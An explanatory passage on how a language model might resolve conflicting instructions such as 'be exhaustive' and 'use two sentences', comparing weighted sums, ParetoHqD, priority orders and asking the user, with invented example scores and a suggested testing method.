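Expertise and accessibility are hard to combine, but a very good writer might manage both. For most subjects, though, no text can follow both "be exhaustive" and "use two sentences". The table gives invented scores for three possible responses.

| Response | Coverage | Brevity | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account, 20 sentences | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial account, 6 sentences | 6 | 4 | 4 |
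| Summary, 2 sentences | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Weights can only change which available response is chosen, and none of these scores 10 on both. A weighted sum picks the full account when coverage has more than about 59% of the weight and the summary when coverage has less. It never picks the partial account, just as it never picked B.

ParetoHqD, Gu and colleagues' method, treats the weights as a direction instead. It draws a line from the ideal point, which combines the best score on each objective, through a second point set by the weights, then fine-tunes a model on high-scoring responses near that line. Here the ideal point is (10, 10), and equal weights put the second point at (6.5, 5). The partial account is about 0.15 from the line and the other two are 5.7 away, so the model would learn from responses like the partial account. Because ParetoHqD selects individual responses, alternating between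 extremes can't be mistaken for a compromise in its training data. Gu and colleagues report that it beat five other methods on two tasks.

The worst-case rule also picks the partial account. For the teacher's usual request, a text between the extremes may be what both readers need. Here, the partial account leaves things out and still runs to six sentences, so it breaks both instructions. A compromise makes sense when partial success has some value, but coming close to a strict length limit has none.

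A priority order avoids this by meeting one instruction in full and then doing as well as possible on the other. The model writes the most informative two sentences it can if the limit comes first, or the shortest complete account if coverage does. MAESTRO's prompt includes a rule of this kind: "When objectives conflict, prefer the ones with higher weights." The rule doesn't cover equal weights, and taken literally it treats a 51% weight the same as a 90% weight. Lee and colleagues tested only the whole message containing the rule, so their results don't isolate its effect. The threshold rewards in *GDPO* are better evidence for a priority order, because they helped the prioritised objective more than a larger weight did.

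The model can also ask the user which instruction matters more. Suppose the response the user wanted is worth 10, the other one is worth 3, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the user's effort in answering. Asking is then worth 9, and guessing is worth more only if the model is more than about 86% sure which response the user wanted. A school that needs thousands of explanations can settle the question once for all of them. The model can't ask the visitors who will read a museum panel, so the curator has to decide.

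There is little evidence on which of these works best. None of the four comparisons in the previous section tested them against each other, and all four score only the response given, so a model that asked a sensible question would lose points. The closest example is a MATO response for which the user weighted informativeness and concision equally. The two running totals rose together, but those preferences don't strictly contradict each other, since a short text can contain a lot of information.

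When it's unclear which instruction matters more, the model can write the two sentences, say that they leave things out, and offer the full account. The short version takes seconds to write, and the user can stop there. To test a model, a developer can give it a few dozen contradictory requests and record which instruction it follows and whether it mentions the conflict. The developer should run each request twice, with the two instructions in opposite orders. If the model always follows whichever instruction comes last, its choice depends on their order instead of the user's weights.
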